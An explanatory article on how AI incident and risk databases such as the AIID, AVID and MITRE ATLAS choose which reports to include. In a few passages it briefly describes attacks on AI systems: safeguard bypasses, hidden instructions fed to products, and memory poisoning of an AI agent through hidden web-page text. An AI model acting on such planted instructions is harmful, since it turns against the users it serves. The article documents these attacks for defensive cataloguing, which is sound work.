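# How community-maintained AI risk databases decide what to include

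## What are AI risk databases, and what does it mean to accept an entry?

AI risk databases are public collections of things that have gone wrong or could go wrong with artificial intelligence. Some list events, such as an arrest that followed a false facial-recognition match. Others list weaknesses in AI software, methods of attacking it, or dangers that researchers have described in print. Non-profit groups, a university and one intergovernmental organisation run the best-known databases, most of which take proposals from anyone. Somebody then has to decide which proposals to include, and that decision determines what readers find when they search, count or cite the entries.

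The field is small and not well funded. In March 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase identified five databases that handle AI incident reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes such databases as dependent mainly on citizens' reports, volunteer data entry, and irregular donations.

### What one entry stands for

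Each entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) represents an event that affected somebody. The same is true of the AIAAIC Repository, whose initials stand for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that both databases draw mostly on news and trade media and let the public submit cases for editors to review. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, also tracks events in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, but it uses software to process news articles, label the events in them and write a reason for each label. The monitor has a broader scope than the other two because it includes "hazards", meaning harms that could plausibly happen but have not. For example, it has an entry for a Federal Reserve survey that listed AI as a leading danger to financial stability.

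AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, collects ways in which general-purpose AI systems fail. AVID's *Database* page distinguishes a "report", which describes one occurrence with supporting evidence, from a "vulnerability", which describes a failure that recurs. MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Neither database requires that anyone was harmed, so a researcher who gets past a chatbot's safeguards in a test could submit the result to AVID.

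The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks that other authors have described in published frameworks. An entry records that someone has identified a danger in print, whether or not it has ever occurred. *From Incidents to Insights* mistakenly lists the repository among incident databases. The mistake is understandable because MIT also runs an incident tracker, which takes its incidents from the AIID.

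A medical case from 2026 shows how much these databases differ in what they record. An Australian patient agreed to let an AI tool transcribe her first appointment with a urologist, and the tool reportedly wrote in her record that she used psychedelic mushrooms, which was false. For the AIID, this is an event that harmed someone. AVID would be more likely to record the tool's tendency to invent statements, if someone could demonstrate it. The case would fit poorly in MITRE ATLAS, since nobody attacked the tool. The MIT repository would not record the appointment, though it could well contain a risk of false information from AI systems, taken from an earlier framework.

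The same case fixes the vocabulary. The Australian broadcaster ABC published an article about the patient, and that article is a *report*: a source document that someone offers as evidence. Sending it to the database with the request that the case go on record makes a *submission*. An *editor*, or reviewer, is a person with authority to accept a submission, reject it, merge it with something already there, or reclassify it. The accepted record is the *entry*, in this case Incident 1695, with a title and a short description in the database's own words. If a second broadcaster covers the story, the entry gains a second report and the number of entries stays the same. A *taxonomy* is a fixed set of categories for labelling entries, so that a reader can, for example, pull up every case in which an AI tool damaged someone's medical record. (AVID's "reports" are entries in this vocabulary, because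 AVID has already accepted them.)

A database can accept an entry without vouching for the story. Under the governing principle in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the AIID records publicly documented allegations and does not independently judge every factual claim. This is why so many of its titles contain the word "reportedly". An AIID entry means roughly that a public source credibly alleges a harm and that an editor found the allegation to be the kind the database records. An entry in the MIT repository contains no allegation about any event. The OECD warns users not to present its monitor's contents as the official view of the organisation or its member countries.

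### The path of a submission

The AIID has the most fully documented procedure. Any database with human editors has to take roughly the same steps, though the order varies and editors often combine several.

A submitter first fills in a form with the source's web address, title, author, publication date and full text. The threshold for submitting is deliberately low. The AI Incident Database's *About* page tells people who are unsure whether an event qualifies to submit it anyway, on the theory that shared criteria will emerge from working through doubtful cases. Editors then decide which submissions to accept.

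An editor next checks whether the submission is in scope. For the AIID, it must describe a specific event in which an AI system played a real part in harm or near harm. Near harm means an event that would readily have caused harm if something outside the system had not prevented it. A paper showing that a type of model is open to a theoretical attack fails this check, and the AIID would file it as an "issue", but AVID might accept it. Rejection by one database is therefore only weak evidence about the quality of the material.

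In the evidence check, editors determine whether at least one source supports the essentials. Atherton and McGregor tell them to open the source and compare it with the form, and not to trust text that software has fetched automatically. They also want editors to confirm that the source establishes AI involvement rather than just reporting a suspicion of it.

Editors then search for duplicates. This is laborious because news outlets describe the same event under different headlines, sometimes months apart, and a lawsuit or an official inquiry can make an old event look new. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. A local newspaper covers it, and a regulator later publishes a notice that it is investigating, so there are two reports of one incident. To catch such overlaps, editors search existing summaries, the names of companies and systems, locations,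 court-case names and alternative spellings. They can still err by counting one event twice or by merging separate events into one record. *Variants* make this harder because they are separate incidents with the same system, similar causes and similar harms as one already on file. To reduce the work, *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes handing part of it to software, which would compare each new report with existing incidents by meaning and suggest likely matches to the maintainers.

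Classification makes the entry comparable with others. AIID editors record who allegedly built the system, who used it, who suffered harm and which systems were involved, and they pair specific names with general classes, such as a named law firm with "law firms". Outside groups can add their own taxonomies. Two annotators independently classify each incident under the CSET taxonomy for AI harms, followed by peer review and random quality checks, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. This labelling can happen well after an entry is published.

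Before publication, the editor goes through a final checklist that covers the title, date, tone and the earlier tests. One item is a "cold reader" check of whether someone who has never seen the news story could understand the title and opening sentence.

Editors continue to update entries after publication. They attach new reports, correct names, and note court rulings or company responses. They may also reverse the decision to accept an entry. Atherton and McGregor allow for reclassifying a record or removing it from the incident collection if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, for example because a supposed deepfake turns out to be authentic footage. The total number of incidents in the AIID therefore depends on the day it is counted.

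### Where the practice came from

The idea came from aviation. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, the post that announced the AIID, explains that aviation distinguishes an "accident", which involves substantial damage or loss of life, from an "incident", in which the risk of an accident rises substantially. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns crew members first. The post attributes an eightyfold fall in fatalities since 1970 to decades of improvements prompted by records of both. Some of aviation's reporting systems rely on official investigators, and others on staff trusting them enough to report. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which had gathered over a million confidential accounts from pilots, mechanics and other staff.

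The other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list from computer security. It gives each publicly known software flaw a single identifier, so that vendors, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same flaw. In 2020 the list held more than 141,000 flaws. The AIID adopted the practice of numbering entries for its incidents.

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on the AIID in late 2018, initially with help from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. It started as a spreadsheet. McGregor (2026) recalls in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that "accidents" and "failures" were rejected for the name because they left out intended harms, and "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" because they did not describe events. "Incidents" covered both misuse and malfunction. The database launched publicly on 18 November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports.

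According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* page, a research assistant, Sam Yoon, assembled most of the AIID's starting collection through Google searches rather than a public submission form. Yoon began with links that Roman Yampolskiy and Catherine Olsson had gathered, searched for keywords taken from them, opened the promising results on the first three pages of each search, and added those with good information about an event. Yoon left out results that were hypothetical or academic, or that involved no real harm. This exclusion fits the argument in McGregor's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), that companies kept repeating mistakes because nobody kept a collective memory of failures in actual use.

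American law requires the aviation industry to report accidents and incidents, but no such requirement supports the AIID. Its founders had to rely on cases notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover, so the methodology page calls them "public incidents". Legislators have since introduced some reporting duties. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) mentions those in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, but they cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases, and the information goes to authorities.

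### How large the databases are

The totals below count different things, and ranking the databases by size would be a mistake.

| Database | Size | Date | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Newest incident number 1697; newest report number 7977 | September 2026 | Events, and the sources attached to them |
| AIAAIC Repository | Over 850 | 2022 | Incidents and controversies |
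| OECD monitor | About 19,051 | November 2026 | Incidents and hazards that software identified in the news |
| AVID | At least 175 in the 2026 series alone | 2026 | Documented occurrences of a failure |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | More than 1,700, from 65 frameworks | Undated | Risks described in published work |

The AI Incident Database (AIID) figures come from its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page and are the highest numbers issued. Editors retire a number when they merge two entries, so the count of live incidents is probably somewhat lower. MIT does not date the figures for its own repository.

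AVID's list shows how much a database's total depends on what it counts as one entry. Of the first 175 reports in its 2026 series, 58 carry over flaws that already had CVE numbers. Another 66 describe ways to bypass AI products' safeguards or feed the products hidden instructions. The remaining 51 record the results of running one automated scanner against one model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, with a separate entry for each probe. An event database might well have combined those 51 results into a single entry or left them out.

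### Why acceptance matters

Researchers use the entries as data. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) examined whether software developers' worries about AI matched what had gone wrong in practice. For the real-world failures, it used all 874 incidents in the AIID on 13 January 2025, which two of the researchers independently sorted into categories. The comparison therefore left out any failure that AIID editors had rejected or that nobody had submitted.

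Other databases build on the AIID's choices too. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in the AIID's reports across 13 categories of harm. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page cautions that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable, and better classification cannot recover incidents missing from the database. The entries also reach the press and policymakers. McGregor notes that the *Guardian* relied on the AIID's analysis when it reported that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale", and that the OECD based its common reporting framework partly on the AIID's earlier work.

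The highest incident number rose to nearly double the January 2025 total in about twenty months. Some of that growth surely reflects more harm from AI, but some reflects where editors looked, so the totals are not a direct measure of harm. The AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least fifteen of them concern Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of manipulated media around the country's election led him to read the local press and then work backwards through older coverage that had drawn little attention abroad. The incidents are genuine, but he warns against using the cluster to judge how often such incidents happen in Kosovo.

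## How does the AI Incident Database decide whether a report becomes an incident?

The Kosovo cases had to pass the same written test as any other submission to the AIID. Atherton and McGregor set out the test in Version 2 of their guide, dated 1 October 2026. An editor has to decide whether the source describes an incident and whether that incident already has an entry.

The maintainers accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. They explain on the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* page that they do not use a fixed definition because scholars have long disputed what artificial intelligence is. Atherton and McGregor treat the rules as defaults, and let an editor depart from one when applying it strictly would make the entry less accurate, harder to follow or less fair to the evidence. They want departures to be narrow, and they ask for a short editor's note when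 one affects the incident's date, the boundary between two entries, or the naming of someone who was harmed.

Editors need some of that freedom. In *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023), Khoa Lam called this decision the most important challenge of the job, because real events sometimes don't fit neatly into the database's definitions.

### The five questions

Editors put these questions to a submission, in this order:

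1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or credible near harm?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

An event is specific if the editor can tell what happened, to whom and in what setting. A general risk or trend is not enough. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives three examples of headlines that do not qualify as incidents. The first was about a Chinese AI "prosecutor" said to press charges with 97% accuracy, but the system had not yet harmed anybody. The second was about the danger of deepfakes to internet relationships and gave no particular case. The third was about small changes to street signs that can fool machine-learning algorithms, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited. The AIID can file such material as issues instead.

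A specific event can still last for years, because Atherton and McGregor accept a traceable series of occurrences. Some of the best-known cases qualify only because of this. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process. It is just as hard to say when the event ended, since many children went into foster care and the families' debts were severe. An editor could reasonably treat each family's case as a separate incident, but the AIID has one entry for the whole affair, Incident 101.

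The editor does not need to know the exact model, but the source must establish that an AI capability was involved, such as prediction, classification or text generation. An organisation calling a programme "AI" is not evidence of this. Atherton and McGregor define "system" broadly to include the sensors, databases, human operators and office routines around a model. A support chatbot that can change account passwords therefore counts as an AI system, even though ordinary software makes the change.

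Editors use a *but-for test* for causation. They exclude a case if the particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. For example, a company might collect employee data for an AI project and then expose it through badly set access controls. Those controls would have exposed the data without any AI, so the leak falls outside the database's scope even if headlines about it mention AI.

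The AI system does not have to be the only or main cause, and it does not have to malfunction. For example, a deepfake that helps a scammer counts even if the image generator worked as its makers intended. Classifying an event as an incident does not determine whether anyone was legally at fault or whether the system had a technical defect.

The possible harms cover physical injury, psychological harm, financial loss, and damage to property, reputations, civil liberties, institutions and the environment. The threshold is low. Atherton and McGregor would admit a court filing that somebody later corrected, an unjustified account suspension, or a reputational injury that soon passed, but they require a documented bad consequence that matters beyond the malfunction itself.

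A service outage usually fails this requirement, even when thousands of users complain, because the complaints show only how many people were inconvenienced. An outage that interrupted emergency care would pass. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 includes an entry for an Arizona college whose AI name-reading system reportedly skipped some graduates and misannounced others at commencement, although this affected far fewer people than a typical chatbot outage. The likely justification is that graduates cannot easily repeat the ceremony, whereas a chatbot user can try again in an hour.

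Political material also needs a documented consequence to count as an incident. A false AI-generated video of a candidate qualifies if it prompts an official complaint. A parody that its maker clearly labelled as AI-generated usually does not, and neither does a campaign image that is merely offensive or misleading.

Harm to society at large is the hardest kind to classify. Paeth and colleagues discuss Incident 348, in which YouTube allegedly recommended election-fraud content disproportionately to users who already doubted the election result. They concede that it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, but argue that the system endangers society if polarised debate is itself a harm. Under the stricter version 2 of the guide, editors should treat a statistical disparity as an issue until they can find identifiable events behind it, so Incident 348 might not qualify as an incident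 today.

Whether the AIID counts an event as a near harm depends on what prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts, because something outside the system prevented the injury. The event usually doesn't count if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the prevention was built into the system. For the same reason, it is a near harm when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice, as long as a source documents both the scam and the intervention. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on does not count.

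Under the same rule, a failed attack on an AI system can qualify if it had a real target, harm was a credible result, and some outside circumstance prevented that harm. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against treating every blocked probe as a near harm, because that would fill the database with routine security traffic.

To meet the evidence requirement, a report needs a source that supports the essentials, and the editor must be able to state any remaining doubt without turning the entry into speculation.

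Atherton and McGregor also list seven kinds of material that editors should presume to be out of scope. Two lack an event: forecasts or thought experiments, and aggregate claims that nobody can trace to particular cases. Stories in which AI is only a funding goal, a destination for data, a corporate connection or a label fail the causation question. Four kinds fail the harm question: general criticism of a product, errors that never leave testing or a private draft, demonstrations of attacks that have hurt nobody, and routine downtime. These are presumptions, so a source of any of these kinds can still qualify if it documents a concrete event that passes the causation and harm questions. For example, a security paper might mention that thieves had already used the weakness it describes.

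### A false citation, before and after filing

AI research tools sometimes give lawyers citations to cases that do not exist. Whether the database counts such a mistake as an incident depends almost entirely on how far the document containing the citations circulates.

| Question | Lawyer catches it in a private draft | Lawyer files it in court |
|---|---|---|
| Specific event? | Yes. A tool invented a case in a particular draft. | Yes. A named party filed a document on a known date. |
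| Identifiable AI system? | Yes, if the lawyer discloses how the error arose. | Yes, even if nobody names the product. |
| Did AI help to cause the harm? | There is no harm to trace. | Yes. Without the tool, the invented case would probably not have appeared. |
| Harm or near harm? | Normally neither. | Yes. The court and the other side must deal with a false authority. |
| Adequate evidence? | Seldom, because the draft is private. | Usually, from the filing and any order or apology. |
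| Result | Product error or issue | Incident |

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1558* is a real example of the filed version. On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings, and opposing lawyers noticed errors in it. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reports that Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring group, wrote to the judge on 18 April and admitted that the errors included AI hallucinations.

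The entry shows how the five questions work when some facts are missing. The editor did not know whose product the firm had used, so the developer is listed only as "generative AI developers". The AI was also not the only cause, because the firm acknowledged that its policies on AI use and citation review had not been followed. The case still passes the but-for test, since careless checking alone would not have produced the invented citations. The editor listed the court, another law firm, the court-appointed liquidators and the parties to the case among those harmed. The evidence is three news articles, and the editor's note links to a court document from 18 April, the date of the apology.

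A less obvious problem arises if a colleague at the firm spots the false case in the private draft an hour before the deadline. The colleague resembles the worker who cuts the robot's power, yet Atherton and McGregor would normally treat the draft as a product error or an issue. Their broad definition of a system could reconcile the two cases. If the system includes the firm's drafting routine, the colleague's check is one of its built-in safeguards, whereas the worker just happened to be near the robot. But a factory might employ someone to watch the robot and cut its power. Careful editors could disagree about whether that person is part of the system, and the guide's examples do not settle the question.

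### New entry or further report?

Once a submission has passed, the editor decides where it belongs. The editor adds a source about an event already on file to the existing entry, even if the source reports more victims, corrects a figure or describes a court ruling. An editor who cannot tell whether two sources describe the same event should keep the report and ask for a review rather than guess. Kate Perkins, another editor in *Editor's Story*, had come across articles that covered several AI harms at once. Editors can attach such an article to several incidents.

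The AI Incident Database can group many reports under one incident. *Incident 541* has 58 reports about *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury suit against an airline in which a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, relied on ChatGPT for research and submitted cases that it had invented. The reports begin with the discovery of the false cases and continue through Schwartz's apology, his request that the judge spare him sanctions, and the eventual fine. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's list of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, records a $5,000 fine on 22 June 2023. The AIID treated the fine as a later stage of the same incident, not a new one.

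Atherton and McGregor class a fine of this kind as a *response*, a concrete action somebody takes because of the incident. Recalls, investigations, refunds and apologies also count. A general policy announcement counts only if its author ties it to the incident or to a defined group of incidents. Editors rewrite the entry's description only if a response or other new information changes the essential event, the harm or AI's role.

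Because later stages are not part of the incident, they don't normally set its date either. Under Version 2, a defective court filing takes the date on which the lawyer filed it. Editors use the date of a lawsuit or investigation only when nobody can establish when the harm occurred. Incident 541 does not follow this rule. It is dated 4 May 2023, when the judge issued an order about the false cases, although the lawyers had filed them earlier. The entry is older than Version 2, and Atherton and McGregor prefer to correct old records in planned batches rather than whenever an editor notices one.

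Editors occasionally have to base an incident on an official action because nothing better exists. Incident 711, for example, records that the American road-safety regulator opened a new investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. An investigation would ordinarily count as a response to an incident. Paeth and colleagues cite the entry as an example of sources that group crashes together without the details an editor would need to separate them. Atherton and McGregor make a similar allowance for recall notices, which can reveal previously undocumented incidents.

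When editors merge duplicate entries, the retired number redirects to the surviving one, so that old citations still lead somewhere.

### Variants

Many AI failures repeat. A translation service that produces an offensive sentence for one user may produce it for thousands, and each case could count as an incident. In 2022, McGregor and colleagues proposed recording later cases as variants of the first incident, because every incident takes an editor's time and leads to further investigation and classification. They gave the example of facial recognition at a checkpoint, where editors would soon be overwhelmed if every wrong match came to light and they had to process each one by hand.

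Two events meet the definition only if they involve the same AI system, substantially similar causes and substantially similar harms. If the system is unknown in either case, or the causes differ substantially, Atherton and McGregor advise linking the two as *related incidents* instead. Related incidents need only share something meaningful, such as an actor, a mechanism or a lawsuit.

Two pairs of cases from 2026 show what the test excludes, and all four cases have their own incident numbers. In March, a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, and two days later a robot from another company, Coco, reportedly did the same. The crashes do not meet the same-system requirement because the robots are different systems, even though the harms match. In the other pair, scammers reportedly used AI-generated images of missing dogs to demand veterinary fees from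 two Florida households. The method was nearly identical, but the titles of the two entries name no image generator, and the requirement cannot be met if nobody knows which one the scammers used.

Variants also require less evidence than other incidents. According to a notice on each incident page, they do not need to have been reported outside the AIID. Someone who experiences a known failure could therefore add their account to the existing incident without waiting for press coverage. This suits McGregor and colleagues' second aim of collecting large sets of inputs that had led to harm, so that developers could test new systems against them.

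A variant has no incident number of its own, which makes it awkward to cite, so McGregor and colleagues proposed the identifier NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#. The namespace is the body that issues the number. At the time this was only the AIID, but they expected that countries might later run their own databases. AIID:541.2 would be the second variant of the *Mata* incident. A plain number would still refer to the original incident, so existing citations would still work.

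In practice, editors often give a repeated failure its own entry. At least nine incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 involve errors in court filings or rulings that somebody attributed to AI. Some plainly fail the variant test because the lawyers used different products, such as Claude in one case and Westlaw's CoCounsel in another. But *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, in which a lawyer was sanctioned over citation errors that the court traced to ChatGPT, looks very much like a variant of *Mata v. Avianca*, and it still has its own entry as Incident 1577.

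The guide contains two possible defences of that choice. Editors may create a new incident when merging would hide distinct people, places or official responses, and *Amarsingh* has its own lawyer, court and sanction. Atherton and McGregor also warn researchers that a product can change substantially while keeping its brand name, so ChatGPT in 2025 may not have been the same system as ChatGPT in 2023. But the first defence would fit almost every court case. Charlotin has counted at least 979 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, which is more than half the number of incident numbers the AIID has issued. Editors will have to use variants more often or leave most such cases out.

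Software is of limited help here. At the bottom of the Sullivan & Cromwell entry, a tool that compares texts suggests "similar incidents": a case of defamation through autocomplete, a fatal Tesla crash, and hate speech on Facebook in Myanmar. Readers can flag mistakes. Atherton and McGregor do not treat a resemblance, whoever notices it, as equivalent to a relationship that an editor has recorded.

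### Campaigns and their parts

Propaganda and fraud often arrive as a stream of posts, images and calls, with no obvious boundary between one event and the next. Atherton and McGregor allow a coordinated campaign to be a single incident if the source presents it as one bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. They generally prefer separate incidents when sources independently document distinct victims, dates, countries or methods, and when readers would find separate entries useful.

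An editor may record the campaign and also give one episode within it its own entry, provided the episode has, for example, a date, victim or consequence worth finding separately. The same article can support both entries, and the editor links them as related. Editors must not create an incident for every post or target.

The AIID was already recording events at both scales before Version 2. Paeth and colleagues describe Incident 602, on Russia's use of AI in campaigns to weaken Western support for Ukraine, as a long-running problem that contains many separate harms. Incident 755 covers a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, because that event had enough reporting to support its own entry. They add that editors cannot always choose the scale, because journalists sometimes combine several episodes into one story and leave out the details needed to separate them.

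A single incident can cover many victims. Discord, a chat platform, reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake in July 2026 after its automated moderation system misjudged harmless images. The database lists the bans as one incident, number 1585.

### When AI is one cause among several

To apply the but-for test, editors must compare what happened with what would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that even a company with full access to the system may be unable to determine this, since logs can be incomplete and systems change. They do not see this as a reason to stop recording incidents, and they note that people in aviation and computer security face similar uncertainty.

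Many cases with mixed causes are still easy to decide. In Incident 518, a New York detective's picture of a suspect was too pixelated to give useful results in a facial-recognition search. He thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so he reportedly searched with Harrelson's face instead, and the search led to an arrest. Although the worst decision was the detective's, the case still qualifies as an incident because he probably would not have arrived at that particular man without the software.

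The but-for test is least satisfying when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. By 2022 the AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. Editors held the reports back until someone could document a misidentification. McGregor and colleagues considered treating the system's existence as the harm, because it infringed Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But they noted that Palestinians might argue that the soldiers at the checkpoint would impose the harms with or without the cameras. If that is right, the case fails the test because Palestinians are also mistreated in other ways. The current wording leaves some room for a different answer, since a case fails only if the harm would likely have occurred in *substantially the same way* without the AI. An editor could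 argue that automatically identifying everyone who passes is a different harm from questioning by a soldier.

The decision therefore depends heavily on which harm the editor records. On 14 August 2023, two Cruise robotaxis reportedly blocked an ambulance in San Francisco that was carrying a man hit by a city bus. He later died. Early coverage linked his death to the delay, but city officials subsequently concluded that the delay had not contributed to it. The case now fails the but-for test if the recorded harm is the death, but easily passes if it is the obstruction of the ambulance. Version 2 ordinarily treats interference with emergency services as enough for an incident.

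The editors kept the entry and gave it a title stating that later reports had cleared Cruise of fault. They explain in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 563* that the case documents an "evolving understanding" of autonomous vehicles in cities. That may be a good reason to preserve a record, but none of the five questions covers it, and the obstruction would have been a firmer basis for inclusion. Still, anyone who opens the page can see the correction. The entry in the OECD's automated monitor is still titled *Cruise Robotaxis Block Ambulance, Contributing to Pedestrian Death in San Francisco* (2023), and its software-generated explanation attributes injury and death directly to the vehicles.

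A similar obstruction in Austin, Texas, tests how little harm an incident can involve. In March 2026 a Waymo robotaxi stopped across a street and briefly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1543* (2026), the local ambulance service said the delay had no significant effect on patient care or operations. The editor still accepted the case and listed patients among the parties allegedly harmed. Accepting it is consistent with the rule on emergency services, but listing patients is harder to justify given the ambulance service's account. City officials later told a public meeting that as many as five Waymo vehicles had blocked responders that night, and the editor added that report to the same entry.

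Some recent entries involve both AI and a deliberate human act. In Incident 1487, ChatGPT allegedly helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. In Incident 1488, someone reportedly consulted it about disposing of a body, before and after the killing of doctoral students at the University of South Florida. Either crime could plausibly have happened without a chatbot. A court might struggle to decide, even after months of evidence, whether it would have happened in substantially the same way, and an AIID editor has to judge this from public sources.

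McGregor and colleagues offered a partial solution in 2022. They explained that in most cases the choice between incident and issue depends on whether someone *alleges* that the event meets the stricter criteria. An editor then does not have to work out what would have happened without the AI system, and only has to find a credible source that claims it made the difference. This approach is workable and suits a database that records allegations without ruling on them. However, it favours harms that somebody has already connected to AI, and a job applicant rejected by an algorithm may never learn that there was anything to allege.

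Some entries have a second judgement on causation, which researchers can use if they need a firmer causal claim. According to their instructions on the AI Incident Database's site, CSET's annotators consider whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the bad outcome, which is stricter than the guide's requirement of an important role. But their but-for test is looser, because they need only find that the harm *may* not have occurred without the technology, while an editor must find that it *probably* would not have. By 2024, CSET's taxonomy covered 214 of the more than 750 incidents in the database.

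## Must the harm already have happened?

The causation tests at the AIID and CSET apply only once something has gone wrong. Researchers often discover a weakness in an AI system before it harms anyone. Some database maintainers reject such discoveries, some accept them with a label, and others put them in a separate class.

### Real attacks only

MITRE ATT&CK, a general catalogue of cyberattack methods from the organisation behind ATLAS, has the strictest rule. According to its *Contribute* page, it excludes hypothetical techniques, proofs of concept that work only in a laboratory, and methods used only by red teams, which are testers who attack a system with its owner's permission. MITRE asks submitters for evidence that real adversaries have used the method and for an explanation of how it differs from the closest techniques already listed. Its staff prioritise commonly used methods with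 clear public references.

This suits defenders, who have to decide what to guard against first. The October 2026 version lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its Enterprise section alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). A defender who reads an entry knows that an attacker has thought the method worth using. If MITRE also admitted everything that works in a laboratory, the list would be longer and defenders could no longer infer this from an entry.

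The October version of ATT&CK expanded its AI-related techniques and added a campaign in which attackers used AI to help them breach Mexican government infrastructure. But the rule delays the addition of new methods. An attacker has to use the method, somebody has to publish evidence of it, and MITRE then has to include it in one of the updates it releases roughly every six months.

Excluding red-team results is harder to defend than excluding hypotheticals, because a red team that breaks into a working system has shown that the system is vulnerable. But ATT&CK's rule depends on whether criminals would bother to use the same method, and a red team's success doesn't show that.

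### Labels for attacks nobody has yet used

MITRE made a different choice for ATLAS, describing a set of new case studies as based on real attacks or realistic red-team exercises (MITRE, 2024). It explained that AI systems face new kinds of attack as well as those that threaten all software. Few attackers had a long public record of using these new methods, so ATLAS would probably have been much shorter under ATT&CK's rule.

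Since September 2025, each technique in the ATLAS data has had a "maturity" label. The release notes for version 5.0.0, in MITRE's *Updates* (2025), define three levels:

- **Feasible:** someone has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** the technique has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used the technique in a real-world incident against an AI-enabled system.

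The same version added several techniques for attacking AI agents, including one that poisons an agent's memory. ATLAS would label this technique feasible if a researcher showed in a paper that hidden text on a web page can plant a false memory in an AI assistant. The label would become demonstrated if a company's red team got the technique to work on a realistic copy of the assistant its staff use, and realized if a thief then used it to redirect a payment. ATLAS can keep one entry throughout and change only the label.

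Some attacks in ATLAS have already done serious financial harm. In one case study, an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial-recognition system led to losses of more than $77 million, according to a MITRE fact sheet (2023).

Readers can now filter techniques by maturity. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the filter helps users weigh emerging threats against mature ones. A small security team might look only at realized techniques, while someone designing a new product would want the feasible ones too. MITRE has also moved ATLAS to monthly releases, which should help keep the labels accurate, since a criminal can try a feasible technique at any time.

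MITRE defines maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use, but the three labels rank the setting in which someone used it. A technique that ten groups have reproduced in the laboratory is still only "feasible", whereas a single poorly documented crime could make it "realized". The "realized" label also requires a threat actor, so a database of accidents would have to change the scheme before using it.

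### A second tier for possible harms

The AIID adopted its second tier because of a backlog. By November 2022 the database held more than 300 incidents and 2,000 reports, along with a queue of submissions that described dangers but no qualifying event. McGregor and colleagues proposed admitting these as *issues*, meaning harms that somebody attributes to an AI system but that have not happened yet or have gone unnoticed.

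The idea of an issue comes partly from computer security, which distinguishes a flaw in web-server software from a particular server exposing private data. An exposure gives other people a reason to fix the flaw, but they shouldn't need to see one before acting. Similarly, an issue is meant to give notice that an incident is likely unless the organisations using the AI system act.

The other model was aviation. In the United States, operators must report accidents but can generally choose whether to report less serious incidents, unless an authority compels them. McGregor and colleagues expected governments to draw similar lines for AI, though in different places. They also thought a lower tier could encourage companies to disclose problems. If a country penalised companies for concealing AI incidents, a company unsure how to classify a problem could disclose it first, perhaps in return for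 a waiver of penalties, and classify it later.

Version 2 of the AIID guide keeps the issue tier. Atherton and McGregor use it for hazards, vulnerabilities and recurring concerns, and for studies that find a pattern of harm without identifying individual cases. Editors do less work on an issue than on an incident, because an issue is a type of report and they write titles, descriptions and tags for incidents.

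### The checkpoint reports

McGregor and colleagues argued for the second tier mainly by citing the nine or more checkpoint reports that editors were holding back. The editors were waiting for someone to document a misidentification, which would give them a specific event to attach the reports to. Until then, the database would contain nothing about the system. Filing the reports as issues would at least make them public.

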